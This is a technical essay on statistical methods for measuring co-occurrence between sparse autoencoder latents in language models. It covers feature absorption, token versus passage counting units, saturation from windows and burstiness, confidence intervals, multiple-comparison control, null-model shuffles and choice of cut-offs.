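In the last row of the table, one latent fires on 200,000 tokens, another fires on 50,000, and they never fire together. A second dictionary could have a latent for French text and a latent for computer code that also fire on 200,000 and 50,000 separate tokens. The columns of zeros and ones that record where each latent fires can be identical in both dictionaries, so any statistic computed from them must give the same result for the nested concepts in the table and the unrelated ones in the second dictionary. More text would not distinguish the two pairs, and neither would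 a lower firing threshold, since the absorbed latent's activation is exactly zero.

The firings alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the decoder directions can help. In the simplest version of Chanin and colleagues' model, complete absorption makes the specific latent's direction the sum of the two concept directions, so its cosine similarity with the general latent is 0.71, compared with about 0 for unrelated concepts. Real cases are less clear. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for words that begin with S, although it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent would have.

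Chanin and colleagues therefore combine directions with an intervention. They use a probe trained on labelled words to find tokens that begin with a given letter but don't activate that letter's latents. Then they estimate which latent's removal most reduces the model's ability to name the letter. They count a token as absorbed if removing one latent has a far larger estimated effect than removing any other, and that latent's direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The method needs labels, and in Gemma 2 2B it works only up to layer 17, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

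Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, judge absorption from decoder directions across whole families of concepts, such as fruit with its apples and pears. They study a more extreme outcome, in which the dictionary keeps a general latent and has no specific ones. Suppose k members of a family are present at once and each departs from the shared direction by an amount α. With a penalty of λ per firing, separate latents cost λk. A single general latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, and is the cheaper choice when

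λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, that means a penalty of at least 2 for two members and 1.25 for five. In exact loss comparisons on artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the value this formula gives in all 30 settings. When the switch happens in a real SAE, there is no apple latent, so its firings can't be counted.

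## Should latents be counted on the same token or in the same passage?

The sheep latent and the animal latent of pair C fire on the same word. A latent for sheep and one for tractors would seldom do that, yet both may be active in every article about hill farming. If we count over tokens, we find only the first pair. Counting over whole articles finds both, but we can't tell from those counts alone which latents fire on the same word and which only share a subject.

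### The units in use

Clarke and colleagues, Levinson, and Balcells and colleagues all counted latents that fire on the same token. A pair scores high when both latents help describe one word in its context, like the latents that fire together on "of" in phrases about quantity.

Li and colleagues counted over blocks of 256 tokens because they wanted latents that fire in the same document "rather than just at the same token". They read at most 1,024 tokens, or four blocks, from each of 50,000 documents. Their clusters, such as the one for mathematics and code, therefore reflect kinds of text more than kinds of word. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* starts from sentences, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* records whether a latent fired anywhere in a text sample.

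Jiang and colleagues used whole documents of up to 2,048 tokens. They took each latent's maximum activation across a document and reduced it to present or absent, so a single firing marks the whole document. This suits properties such as tone or subject, which may not show on every word.

The amount of surrounding text used to learn numerical representations of words, called the context window, has a similar effect. According to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), using a sentence, paragraph or document as context is like using a very large window, and it groups words by topic. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) adds that small windows group words with similar functions. The parallel is loose because these methods compare words by their neighbours and, unlike latents, two words can't share a position.

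There is also direct evidence that counting only on the same token is too narrow for some latents. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text, so two latents for one subject can easily fire in the same passage but never on the same token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found that when a latent fires, the activation vector points further than usual along the latent's direction, and part of this excess remains on later tokens. The excess faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts made by joining sentences from different documents, which suggests that it depends partly on the document's subject.

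Counting over longer units may also recover some pairs that absorption hides. If the sheep latent fires in place of the animal latent on the word "sheep", the two never fire together there. The animal latent may still fire on "flock" or "livestock" a line later, and a count over passages would then link the two latents. But it would also link sheep and tractors, so the link doesn't prove nesting.

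### How a window raises the firing rate

Suppose that a latent fires on each token with probability p, whatever happens on the other tokens. It stays silent on one token with probability 1 − p and on all w tokens of a block with probability (1 − p)^w. The share of blocks in which it fires at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^w

For w = 256, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens would appear in 92% of blocks, and one that fires on 0.1% would appear in 23%. Such rates are ordinary. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses latents from Gemma Scope, classes a rate below 0.1% as low and one above 0.5% as high. The average latent in the dictionary that Li and colleagues used fires on about 0.25% of tokens and would appear in 47% of blocks.

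| Tokens in the unit | Rate for p = 0.001 | Jaccard by chance | Rate for p = 0.01 | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 20 (a sentence) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 256 (a block) | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 (a document) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.99997 | 0.9999 |

The chance columns give P/(2 − P), the Jaccard index of two independent latents that both have rate P. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of tokens thus have an index of 0.005 per token and 0.86 per block. An ordinary cut-off of 0.1 or 0.5 would keep every such pair when counting by block.

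Phi and PMI don't have this problem. If two latents fire independently on every token, the share of blocks that contain both is the product of the two block rates, so phi and PMI are 0 for blocks of any length. Longer blocks do lower PMI's maximum, which falls from 6.64 bits at a rate of 0.01 to 0.11 bits at a rate of 0.92. Phi's maximum also falls if the two rates differ. For example, it is 0.31 for token rates of 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.16 for the matching block rates.

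The loss is easiest to see in a pair of associated latents. In the next table, each latent fires at random places, and the associated latents share half of their firings on the same tokens.

| Pair | Jaccard, token | Jaccard, block | Phi, token | Phi, block | PMI, token | PMI, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.01, independent | 0.005 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate 0.01, half shared | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 5.6 | 0.03 |
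| Rate 0.001, independent | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate 0.001, half shared | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 9.0 | 1.4 |

At a firing rate of 0.01, the Jaccard index per block barely differs between a strong association and none, phi falls by more than half, and PMI falls almost to zero. At 0.001, phi hardly changes, so blocks of 256 tokens are much safer for rare latents than for common ones.

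When the rate is close to 1, the informative units are the few where a latent is absent. At 1,024 tokens, a latent with a token rate of 0.01 would be missing from about one document in 30,000. If two such latents were both missing from one document and no others, their phi would be 1, with no more evidence than for pair D. The normalised measure in *Anatomy of Post-Training* has the same weakness. It divides the mutual information of two latents by the geometric mean of their entropies, which are nearly 0 for latents that are almost always present. It also ignores direction, so two latents that co-occur less often than expected by chance can score as high as two that co-occur more often.

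### Clustered firings

Real firings are spread unevenly, as words are. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) cites a result by Kenneth Church that if a topical word has probability p of appearing in a text, its probability of appearing twice is about p/2, rather than the p² expected if occurrences were independent. With p = 0.01, that means one text in 200 instead of one in 10,000. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) found that in *Don Quixote* the gaps between occurrences of "y" ("and") were close to what random placement would give, whereas the names Quijote and Sancho came in bursts.

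A latent for a topic probably behaves like the names. The block rate then depends on how many times the latent fires in a block where it fires at all. Call that average m. If the blocks cover every token, then

P = wp / m

This holds for any arrangement of the firings. With p = 0.01 and w = 256, there are 2.56 firings per block on average. Random placement gives m = 2.77 and the rate of 0.92 found above. If the firings come in bursts, with 20 in each block where the latent fires, the rate is only 0.13, and the Jaccard index expected by chance drops from 0.86 to 0.07. Bursts therefore make topical latents less prone to saturation, and the formula for random placement can greatly exaggerate the problem.

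The problem is worse for latents that fire regularly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a latent that fires at the beginnings of sentences. Such a latent counts as present in nearly every sentence, even though it doesn't fire on most tokens.

Because the arrangement matters so much, a researcher should measure each latent's P directly from the blocks instead of calculating it from p. A latent whose measured P is far below the formula's value fires in bursts, which is also a quick hint that it follows a topic.

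Latents also differ in how long they persist. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained an SAE in which each latent carries a running state from token to token and learns what share of it to keep. Most latents learned to keep little, but a small minority kept a lot. A state that keeps 90% per token halves in about 7 tokens, and one that keeps 99% halves in about 69. No single window length fits both, so finding both topics and phrases in the same dictionary may require counting at two or more lengths.

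### Overlapping blocks, repeated firings and unequal documents

Separate blocks are the simplest to count, but they cut some passages in two. Two firings that are 20 tokens apart fall into different 256-token blocks about 8% of the time. A window that slides forward one token at a time avoids such cuts. It also gives closer firings more weight, since two firings on the same token share 256 windows and two firings 128 tokens apart share 128. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* describes a steeper weighting in GloVe, a method for learning word representations, which gives a neighbour at distance d a weight of 1/d.

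Sliding windows make the counts look much more reliable than they are. Pair D's single joint firing would appear in 256 windows, enough to pass any reasonable minimum count, even though it is only one event. A million tokens yield almost a million sliding windows but only about 3,900 non-overlapping blocks.

Blocks should also stop at the ends of documents. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one sequence. Its SAE's training encourages latents to change smoothly from token to token. The latents mostly switched on and off at the joins, but some kept firing in later, unrelated texts. Cutting the blocks at the joins doesn't remove this leakage, because the language model has already processed the earlier text, so it's safer to run each document through the model separately.

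The next choice is whether a latent that fires 50 times in a block should count once or more than once. Counting it once, as Li and colleagues did, gives a single stray firing the same weight as 50 firings. Multiplying the two latents' firing counts keeps the difference, but one block in which each fires 50 times adds 2,500 to the total, as much as 2,500 blocks in which each fires once.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, faced a similar choice when they used latents as search terms for documents. Summing a latent's activations over the document worked consistently but only slightly better than taking the maximum, which they think discards the evidence of repeated weaker activations. By default, they then took the square root of each sum, because search formulas normally use word counts and a sum of activation strengths is not a count. The best rule for document search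 may not be the best rule for counting associations.

A compromise between the two is to count a passage only if the latent fires in it at least twice. When Jiang and colleagues compared datasets, they counted the documents in which a latent was active on more than one token. For a latent that fires at random on 0.1% of tokens, this rule would cut the share of 256-token blocks counted from 23% to 3%. By Church's estimate, about half of the texts that contain a topical word would still count, so the rule removes a much larger share of scattered noise than of topics.

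Unequal document lengths cause the most distortion. A latent that fires at random on 0.1% of tokens appears in about 10% of 100-token comments and 86% of 2,000-token articles. In a collection that is half comments and half articles, two unrelated latents with this firing rate each appear in 48% of the documents. Both appear in 38%, compared with the 23% expected if their appearances were independent across documents. Their phi is 0.59 and their PMI is 0.72 bits, entirely because a latent is more likely to appear in a longer document. Phi and PMI correct for how common each latent is overall, but not for differences in document length.

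Using blocks of equal length removes the effect of document length, but it splits documents. BM25, a search engine scoring formula that Clavié and colleagues applied to their latents, instead discounts a term's frequency in documents longer than average. A yes-or-no count has no frequency to discount, so researchers who use one have to compare documents of similar length or calculate the expected count separately for each length.

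Counting over longer units also gives fewer observations. Li and colleagues used 50,000 documents, which contained up to 51 million tokens but at most 200,000 blocks. Neighbouring blocks of one document usually share a subject, so the number of independent observations is closer to 50,000. Jiang and colleagues used 5,000 internet comments in one analysis. The smaller count often better reflects the amount of independent evidence. If all 80 shared firings of pair B came from four documents, counting tokens would give 80 pieces of evidence when there are only about four.

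### When a document-level pair is really a same-token pair

Counting over documents can also cause the opposite error. Two latents may appear in the same documents only because they fire on the same word, and a reader would mistake them for two separate properties that go together.

Jiang and colleagues searched for surprising associations by looking for pairs of latents with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels, because an association between "dog" and "pet" is of little interest. Some of the pairs they found fired mostly on the same token or on consecutive tokens. They explain that either the labels were poor and both latents represented one concept, or a rarer token activated both. Searching for dissimilar labels makes the first case more likely, since a wrong label can make two near-duplicates look unrelated. In their analysis of real data, they filter out such pairs as trivial and also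 skip pairs whose labels describe syntax.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* gives an example of such a pair. Its graph had an edge between a latent labelled "yellow" and one for national parks. The sentences behind the edge were mostly about Yellowstone, so the edge came from a place name rather than the colour. The automated system that labels the graph's edges can detect this by comparing sentences where both latents fire with sentences where only one does.

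It's better to filter pairs by deleting the firings that fall on the same or adjacent tokens and then counting again how many documents still contain both latents. A pair that passes this filter has some link at the level of the passage. A simpler filter would record the smallest distance between the two latents' firings in each document that contains both. If that distance is 0 or 1 in 54 of 60 documents, only six documents suggest a link beyond the shared word. But a dense latent fires near almost every other latent, so it would fail this test with every partner. Two latents that share a topic may also fire on the same token by chance.

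The filter suits a search for themes or biases in a collection of texts, but it removes exactly the pairs needed to study how several latents describe one word, as Clarke and colleagues did.

### Comparing units on the same latents

No published study appears to have compared token-level and window-level association for the same latents. The closest is *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs*, which compares four units of text longer than a token on one set of latents but has no single-token graph.

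The researchers ran a biology textbook through Gemma 2 with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 65,000 latents. They first removed latents that had little to do with biology. To do this, they ranked the latents by how much more active they were in the textbook than in a history book and a geology book, and by how strongly they concentrated in particular parts of the textbook. They shortlisted 30,000 and used an automated review of example sentences to choose which of those to keep.

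The researchers counted a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeded a threshold, which they set for each latent from the distribution of its sentence scores. They excluded special tokens. This exclusion matters more for long units than for single tokens, since a latent that fires on an opening marker would otherwise be present in every document. A paragraph, subchapter or chapter contained the latent if at least one of its sentences did. For each type of unit, they computed the Jaccard index between latents and kept each latent's strongest neighbours.

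They then checked how well each graph matched the book's own organisation:

| Unit | Match with chapters | Match with subchapters | Edge weight within a chapter | Distance within ÷ between chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.005 | 0.849 | 87% | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 2.190 | 0.836 | 81% | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 1.109 | 0.226 | 58% | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.995 | 0.247 | 23% | 0.983 |

The first two columns give the scaled mutual information between the groups in the graph and the textbook's labels, and can exceed 1. A lower distance ratio is better. Sentences and paragraphs did about equally well, and the larger units did much worse, even at recovering chapters. In the chapter graph, latents from the same chapter were hardly closer together than latents from different ones.

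The researchers explain the decline by suggesting that sentences and paragraphs preserve more of the local signal. Saturation probably contributes too. A latent that fires in one sentence counts as active in the whole chapter, so a larger unit can only raise a latent's rate, and the Jaccard index rises with it whether or not two latents are related. Building the same four graphs with phi would show how much of the decline comes from the measure and how much from the unit. The scores also partly reflect the filter applied before the graphs were built, which favoured latents that concentrate in particular parts of the book.

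The missing comparison would take little compute. Token firings determine which latents are present in each block and document, so one pass over the text would give all the counts.

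## How many co-firings make an association trustworthy?

A co-firing count is an estimate from one sample of text. The latents of pair B fired together on 80 of their 100 firings, but in another million tokens the number might be 74 or 85. Counts based on fewer firings are less stable, and ranking pairs by PMI puts the least stable ones first.

### The range around a small count

A conditional firing probability is a share: k co-firings out of n firings. The textbook margin of 1.96 standard deviations on either side fails when n is small. For pair D, with 1 co-firing in 10, it runs from −0.09 to 0.29, and a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval behaves better. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

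( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true share if the firings are independent. Pair B's interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87. Pair D's runs from 0.02 to 0.40, so its latents might share one firing in fifty or two in five.

Even 0.02 is about 1,800 times the share that chance predicts for pair D. Two unrelated latents with these firing rates would fire together in only one of every 10,000 samples of this size. If a researcher had picked pair D in advance, its one co-firing would be quite good evidence of a link. But researchers usually find such a pair by searching through all the pairs.

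For unrelated latents, phi measured over N tokens varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, whatever their firing rates. That is 0.001 for 1 million tokens, 0.00045 for the 5 million tokens of the Gemma 2 9B scan that Levinson calls underpowered, and 0.0003 for 10 million.

Treating any phi beyond three or four standard deviations as real assumes that phi follows a normal distribution. The usual rule of thumb is that this approximation needs an expected count of at least 5. In a million tokens, two equally common latents reach that only if each fires about 2,200 times. At the firing rates of pair D, phi is just below 0 in 9,999 samples out of 10,000 and about 0.1 in the remaining one. The standard deviation is still 0.001, matching the formula, so that one sample lies 100 standard deviations out, which would be practically impossible under a normal distribution.

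For small counts the Poisson distribution is the right tool. If two latents are unrelated and their expected count is E, they fire together exactly k times with probability

e^(−E) E^k / k!

### Chance among 302 million pairs

A dictionary of 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs. If each latent fires on 100 of 10 million tokens, at random and independently of the others, the expected count for each pair is 100 × 100 / 10,000,000, or 0.001. About 300,000 pairs will still fire together at least once by chance, each with a PMI of about 10 bits, far above the 3 bits that Church and Hanks found interesting for words. On average, about 150 pairs will fire together at least twice, and 0.05 pairs at least three times.

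The table repeats the calculation for other firing counts. Its last column gives the smallest co-firing count that, on average, fewer than 0.1 unrelated pairs would reach.

| Firings per latent | Expected count | PMI of one co-firing (bits) | Pairs with 1 or more | Pairs with 2 or more | Pairs with 3 or more | Co-firings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 16.6 | 3,000 | 0.015 | almost 0 | 2 |
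| 100 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 300,000 | 150 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 29 million | 1.4 million | 47,000 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | −3.3 | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all | 36 |

Three co-firings are convincing evidence of an association for latents that fire 100 times but worthless for latents that fire 1,000 times, so no single minimum count suits a whole dictionary.

Low counts distort phi and the Jaccard index less than they distort PMI. If two latents fire 100 times each and co-fire once, phi is 0.01 and the Jaccard index is 0.005, both below any sensible cut-off. But every measure can be misleading when latents are very rare. One co-firing gives a phi of 0.1 if each latent fires ten times, and a Jaccard index of 0.11 if each fires five times.

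### Bursts within documents

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that firings fall at random across the whole text, whereas topic latents fire in bursts. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and each latent fires 20 times in each of five documents. Two unrelated latents share a document with probability about 0.0025. When they do, each fires on 20 of the same 1,000 tokens, so they are quite likely to fire together on at least one token.

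The average number of co-firings per pair is still 0.001, but the co-firings now come in clumps. About 250,000 pairs fire together at least once, slightly fewer than before. About 44,000 do so at least twice, up from 150, and about 4,700 at least three times, up from 0.05. A minimum of three co-firings, which was safe under random placement, now lets through thousands of pairs that fire together by chance.

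A bootstrap over documents gives a confidence interval that treats the document as the unit of evidence. The researcher stores each document's counts separately, then repeatedly draws as many documents as the sample contains, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic from each draw. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A pair that depends on a few documents gets a wide interval, because some draws include those documents several times and others leave them out.

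Suppose pair B's 80 co-firings come from four documents, 20 from each, and the latent's other 20 firings are scattered over 20 more documents. The bootstrap interval for the share of the latent's firings that are co-firings then runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 from the Wilson formula. Pair D's single co-firing is missing from about 37% of the draws, so the lower end of its interval is 0. In a large sample, if all of a pair's co-firings come from k documents, about e^(−k) of the draws contain none of them. That fraction falls below 2.5% only when k is at least 4. If the bootstrap takes too much compute, requiring co-firings in at least four different documents gives much of the same benefit.

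*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this kind of resampling on latents from a model that predicts protein structure. For its enrichment statistics, it resamples whole proteins 2,000 times, because the residues within a protein are not independent. For statistics that pool latents from 21 layers, it resamples whole layers. Storing per-document counts for 302 million pairs is infeasible, so a less demanding rule has to shortlist pairs before the bootstrap.

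### Minimum counts

The simplest rule is to drop rare latents before counting pairs. The study of concept hierarchies in image models discarded latents that fired on fewer than 20 images. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) selected 2,048 of 24,576 latents, all active on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens. At the lower limit, a latent fires 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, and two such latents would fire together 10 times on average if they were independent.

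*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) kept latents that fired on between 0.5% and 50% of 106,360 driving scenes. According to the paper, latents below the lower limit fire too rarely for reliable correlations. The rule removed about a third of the 384 latents, 125 for firing too rarely and one for firing too often. About 33,000 pairs remained, and two latents at the lower limit would fire together by chance in between two and three scenes on average, so chance co-firing is a minor concern. In a language model's dictionary, the same rule could remove the most specific latents, which are often the ones a reader wants to see.

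A minimum co-firing count is more precise because it removes pairs instead of latents. But as the table shows, the right minimum depends on the firing rates, so a fixed one is too strict for rare latents and too lenient for common ones. Setting the minimum for each pair with the Poisson formula solves this with little extra work, although the minimum is still too lenient when latents fire in bursts.

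### Smoothing, lower limits and the log-likelihood ratio

Researchers can also adjust the score. One way is to add 1 to both the co-firing count and the expected count before taking the ratio:

smoothed PMI = log₂( (n_ij + 1) / (E + 1) )

When both counts are well above 1, this changes little. When both are far below 1, the result is close to 0. Another adjustment, common in work on word meanings, multiplies PMI by n_ij/(n_ij + 1) and by m/(m + 1), where m is the firing count of the rarer latent. A pair with one co-firing loses at least half its score. The log-likelihood ratio tests independence, as chi-squared does, but behaves better on rare events. It is twice the sum, over the four cells, of the actual count times the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected count.

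| Pair | PMI | Discounted PMI | Smoothed PMI | Lower end of the share | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: two common latents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.098 | 0 |
| **B**: two rare latents | 12.97 | 12.68 | 6.33 | 0.71 | 1,469 |
| **C**: a general and a specific latent | 6.64 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 0.96 | 922 |
| **D**: two very rare latents | 13.29 | 6.04 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 17 |

The fifth column gives the lower end of the Wilson interval for the share of the rarer latent's firings on which the other latent also fires. Both versions of PMI and the log-likelihood ratio now rank the pairs B, C, D, A, the order most readers of the four tables would choose.

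Smoothed PMI depends on sample size, so its values from samples of different sizes are not comparable. If doubling the text doubled every count, pair B's PMI would stay at 12.97 bits, but its smoothed PMI would rise from 6.33 to 7.30. The discount also removes too little in a large dictionary. In the example with 302 million pairs, the 300,000 accidental pairs with one co-firing still score about 4.9 bits, the same as a well-supported pair that fires together 30 times as often as expected.

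Ordinary PMI counts only exact matches to a pair. Yokoi and colleagues smooth it by also giving credit for similar pairs, so their measure can score a combination that never occurred. They designed it for sentences. For latents, one could measure similarity by decoder direction, and co-firings of similar pairs would then count towards a rare pair's score. However, the score would partly reflect decoder geometry, so it would no longer be separate evidence about firing.

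The lower end of an interval is easy to explain and automatically penalises small samples. But a 95% interval is 95% reliable only for a pair chosen in advance. Across 302 million pairs, roughly 7.5 million intervals would lie entirely above the true value, and those pairs would be concentrated near the top of the list. Pair A also shows that the lower end needs to be compared with the base rate expected for unrelated latents, here 0.10.

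The log-likelihood ratio measures how much evidence there is for an association, not how strong the association is. Two latents that each fire on 500,000 of a million tokens and share 260,000 of them score 1,600, above pair B, although their phi is only 0.04. The ratio therefore works well for filtering pairs but poorly for ranking them. The usual cut-off of 3.84 allows a 5% chance of a false positive in one test, and dividing that 5% among 302 million pairs raises the cut-off to about 41. Pairs B and C pass easily and pair D fails. In the example, a pair with two co-firings scores 26 and a pair with three scores 42, so the test gives the same minimum of three as the Poisson calculation.

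### Controlling the share of false pairs

Dividing the error rate among all pairs protects against even one false pair, and for most purposes this is too strict. A researcher who draws a graph with thousands of edges can live with a few wrong ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false pairs among those kept, for example to 10%. It works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m pairs, which is the probability that chance alone would give at least that many co-firings.
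2. Sort the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than 0.1 × r / m.
4. Keep the first r pairs.

Suppose that in the example 400,000 pairs fire together at least once and 5,000 of them do so at least twice. Chance accounts for about 300,000 of the 400,000, which is too many to justify keeping them all. It accounts for only about 150 of the 5,000, or 3%, so the procedure keeps those 5,000 pairs.

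The result depends on the p-values. If these are computed without accounting for bursts, the true share of false pairs may be many times higher than 10%. The guarantee also applies to the list as a whole and gives little assurance about any one edge. Because each latent belongs to 24,575 pairs, one badly behaved latent can add many false edges. A few researchers have begun to use such controls on latents. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies the procedure to a graph built from repeated samples, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a related method, knockoffs, to choose single latents that predict a label.

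### Null models

Judging whether an association is trustworthy requires a null model, a rule for producing data in which no real association exists. The simplest null model shuffles each latent's firings across the tokens separately, so each latent keeps its firing rate but fires at random positions. The expected count and the Poisson formula already assume this model, so a researcher doesn't need to run the shuffle.

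Separate shuffling has a weakness: it evens out the number of latents active per token, which can vary a great deal in real data. Suppose that half of the tokens have 20 active latents and the other half have 62, an average of 41. Tokens in the first half have 190 co-firing pairs each and those in the second have 1,891, so the average is about 1,040. After separate shuffling, nearly every token has close to 41 active latents, and the average falls to about 840. The real text therefore has 24% more co-firings than expected from shuffling, even if no latent tends to fire with any particular other. A typical pair would have a PMI of 0.31 bits. For two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, phi would be 0.0024, which is more than seven standard deviations from 0 in a sample of 10 million tokens. With enough text, separate shuffling would make almost every pair of fairly common latents look associated.

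A better shuffle preserves the number of active latents on each token as well as each latent's firing count. Ecologists use it for tables of species and sites. Each step chooses two latents and two tokens such that, of those two tokens, the first latent fires only on the first and the second latent only on the second. The step then swaps them, so that each latent fires on the other token instead. Neither count changes, and after enough swaps the table is otherwise random.

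With 10 million tokens and 41 active latents on each, the table has 410 million firings, and the shuffle needs several exchanges per firing. A cheaper approximation multiplies every expected count by the same factor, here 1.24. This leaves a ranking by PMI unchanged but moves the point that stands for "no association". A TopK SAE hardly needs the correction because it always has K active latents. (With K = 41, unrelated pairs fire together about 2% less often than the expected count.)

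Keeping the number of active latents on each token fixed can also hide a real association. If mathematical text activates a large group of related latents at once, those tokens have many active latents because of the association, and the shuffle treats part of it as background.

Neither shuffle keeps the bursts. To keep them, a researcher can swap a latent's whole firing pattern between documents of the same length. *Beyond Token Scale* makes a comparison of this kind to test whether a single latent persists from one passage to the next. Swapping whole documents doesn't preserve the number of active latents per token, so it's worth also running a shuffle that does and keeping only pairs that stand out from both.

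Shuffled data can also correct for the number of pairs searched. The researcher records the highest score among all pairs in each shuffled copy and uses the value that only 5% of the copies exceed as the threshold. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for latents that differ between labelled groups of text, taking the highest score in each copy regardless of which latent produced it. The choice of statistic matters. The paper uses the raw difference between groups because dividing each difference by its spread gave larger values for random labels than for the real ones. PMI would cause a similar problem for pairs, because the highest PMI in a shuffled copy comes from the rarest latents that happened to fire together, and no pair of common latents could exceed it.

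### Where to put the association cut-off

Many studies use a round number as the threshold. Balcells and colleagues set every similarity below 0.1 to zero for all four of their measures, and in one graph drew edges where the Jaccard index exceeded 0.1. But a cutoff of 0.1 is a different standard for each measure. Their paper lists sample pairs of latents at several levels of similarity. In a pair just above 0.1 on the Jaccard index, one latent responds to crime and violence against particular groups and the other to criminal charges. At 0.10 on the Pearson correlation, one responds to laws and regulations and the other to general commentary. At 0.13 on sufficiency, one responds to hats and the other to university names. These examples are illustrations at best, because the paper gives only about two pairs per level and GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. The difference also shows in the arithmetic,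 since for rare latents a Jaccard index of 0.1 implies a phi of at least about 0.18.

Jiang and colleagues kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 in samples of 5,000 documents. They used a cut-off of 0.8 in a test on 10,000 texts, some of which they had written to contain a known association. In a sample of 5,000 documents, two latents that each fire in five documents and share one have an NPMI of 0.62, which passes the 0.6 cut-off. If 1,000 latents were that rare, about 2,500 pairs of them would share a document by chance. An NPMI cut-off should therefore be used with a minimum firing count.

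Jiang and colleagues checked their choice by having a language model judge independently which documents contained each concept, then recomputing NPMI from its answers. The pairs above the cut-off generally still had high values, while most of 100 randomly chosen pairs had low ones. This check can detect wrong labels and stray firings, but not concepts that occurred together by chance, because the language model read documents from the same sample and would find the concepts together there too.

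A percentile cutoff avoids the need to choose a threshold in the units of the measure. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps the top 1% of pairs by normalised mutual information before looking for clusters. For 24,576 latents, that would be about 3 million edges, or about 245 per latent. The count would be the same even if all the latents fired independently. The percentile controls the density of the graph, which is useful for clustering, but it does not protect against chance associations.

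A null model can be used to set the cut-off. The researcher computes the same statistic on the real and the shuffled data, then lowers the cut-off until the shuffled data yield, for example, one pair for every ten in the real data. Doing this separately for rare, medium and common latents avoids using one compromise cut-off for all of them. With enough text, even a trivial association can be distinguished from chance, so the researcher still has to decide how strong a link must be to matter, as Balcells and colleagues did when they chose their Pearson cut-off of 0.95 by hand.

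Whichever cut-off is chosen, repeating the analysis with others takes little extra work. The self-driving study reports how its clusters change as the correlation cut-off varies around its main value of 0.35. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, the graphs shrank noticeably at very high cut-offs, but the comparison between types of SAE stayed much the same.

### How much text is enough?

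Two latents that each fire once in 100,000 tokens and share a tenth of their firings fire together about once in a million tokens. In 2 million tokens, they have about a one-in-three chance of firing together at least three times. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 6.3 million tokens, or ten times as many if both latents are ten times as rare and still share a tenth of their firings.

The threshold of ten co-firings that Balcells and colleagues used is stricter than necessary for latents that fire 100 times. But two unrelated latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would co-fire ten times on average in 10 million tokens, and about 42% of such pairs would exceed the threshold.

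The paper compared correlations from 10 million and 100 million tokens and found an average change of 0.00019. By the margin for phi, chance alone would make correlations between unrelated latents differ by about 0.00025 between samples of these sizes, so the average change is about what noise would produce. The two samples also agreed on 97.7% of the entries without a value, which the paper attributes to latents that never fired together. Comparing only the pairs above the cut-off, in two halves of the text that share no documents, would have tested the strong associations directly.

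### Linking latents from a handful of prompts

At the other extreme, Deng and colleagues link latents using single prompts of about 30 tokens. A typical prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then asks for the capital of another country. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they keep every latent that is among the five strongest on at least one token. They connect two latents in neighbouring layers if the Pearson correlation of their activations across the prompt exceeds 0.9. They then drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general and treat each connected group as a candidate for a concept or a relation.

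A correlation computed over 30 tokens is a very unreliable estimate. If two latents each fire on only one token of a prompt, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. With five such latents per token in each layer, a 30-token prompt would give 750 perfectly correlated pairs between two neighbouring layers, whether or not the latents had related meanings. A high correlation in one prompt mostly shows that two latents respond to the same word.

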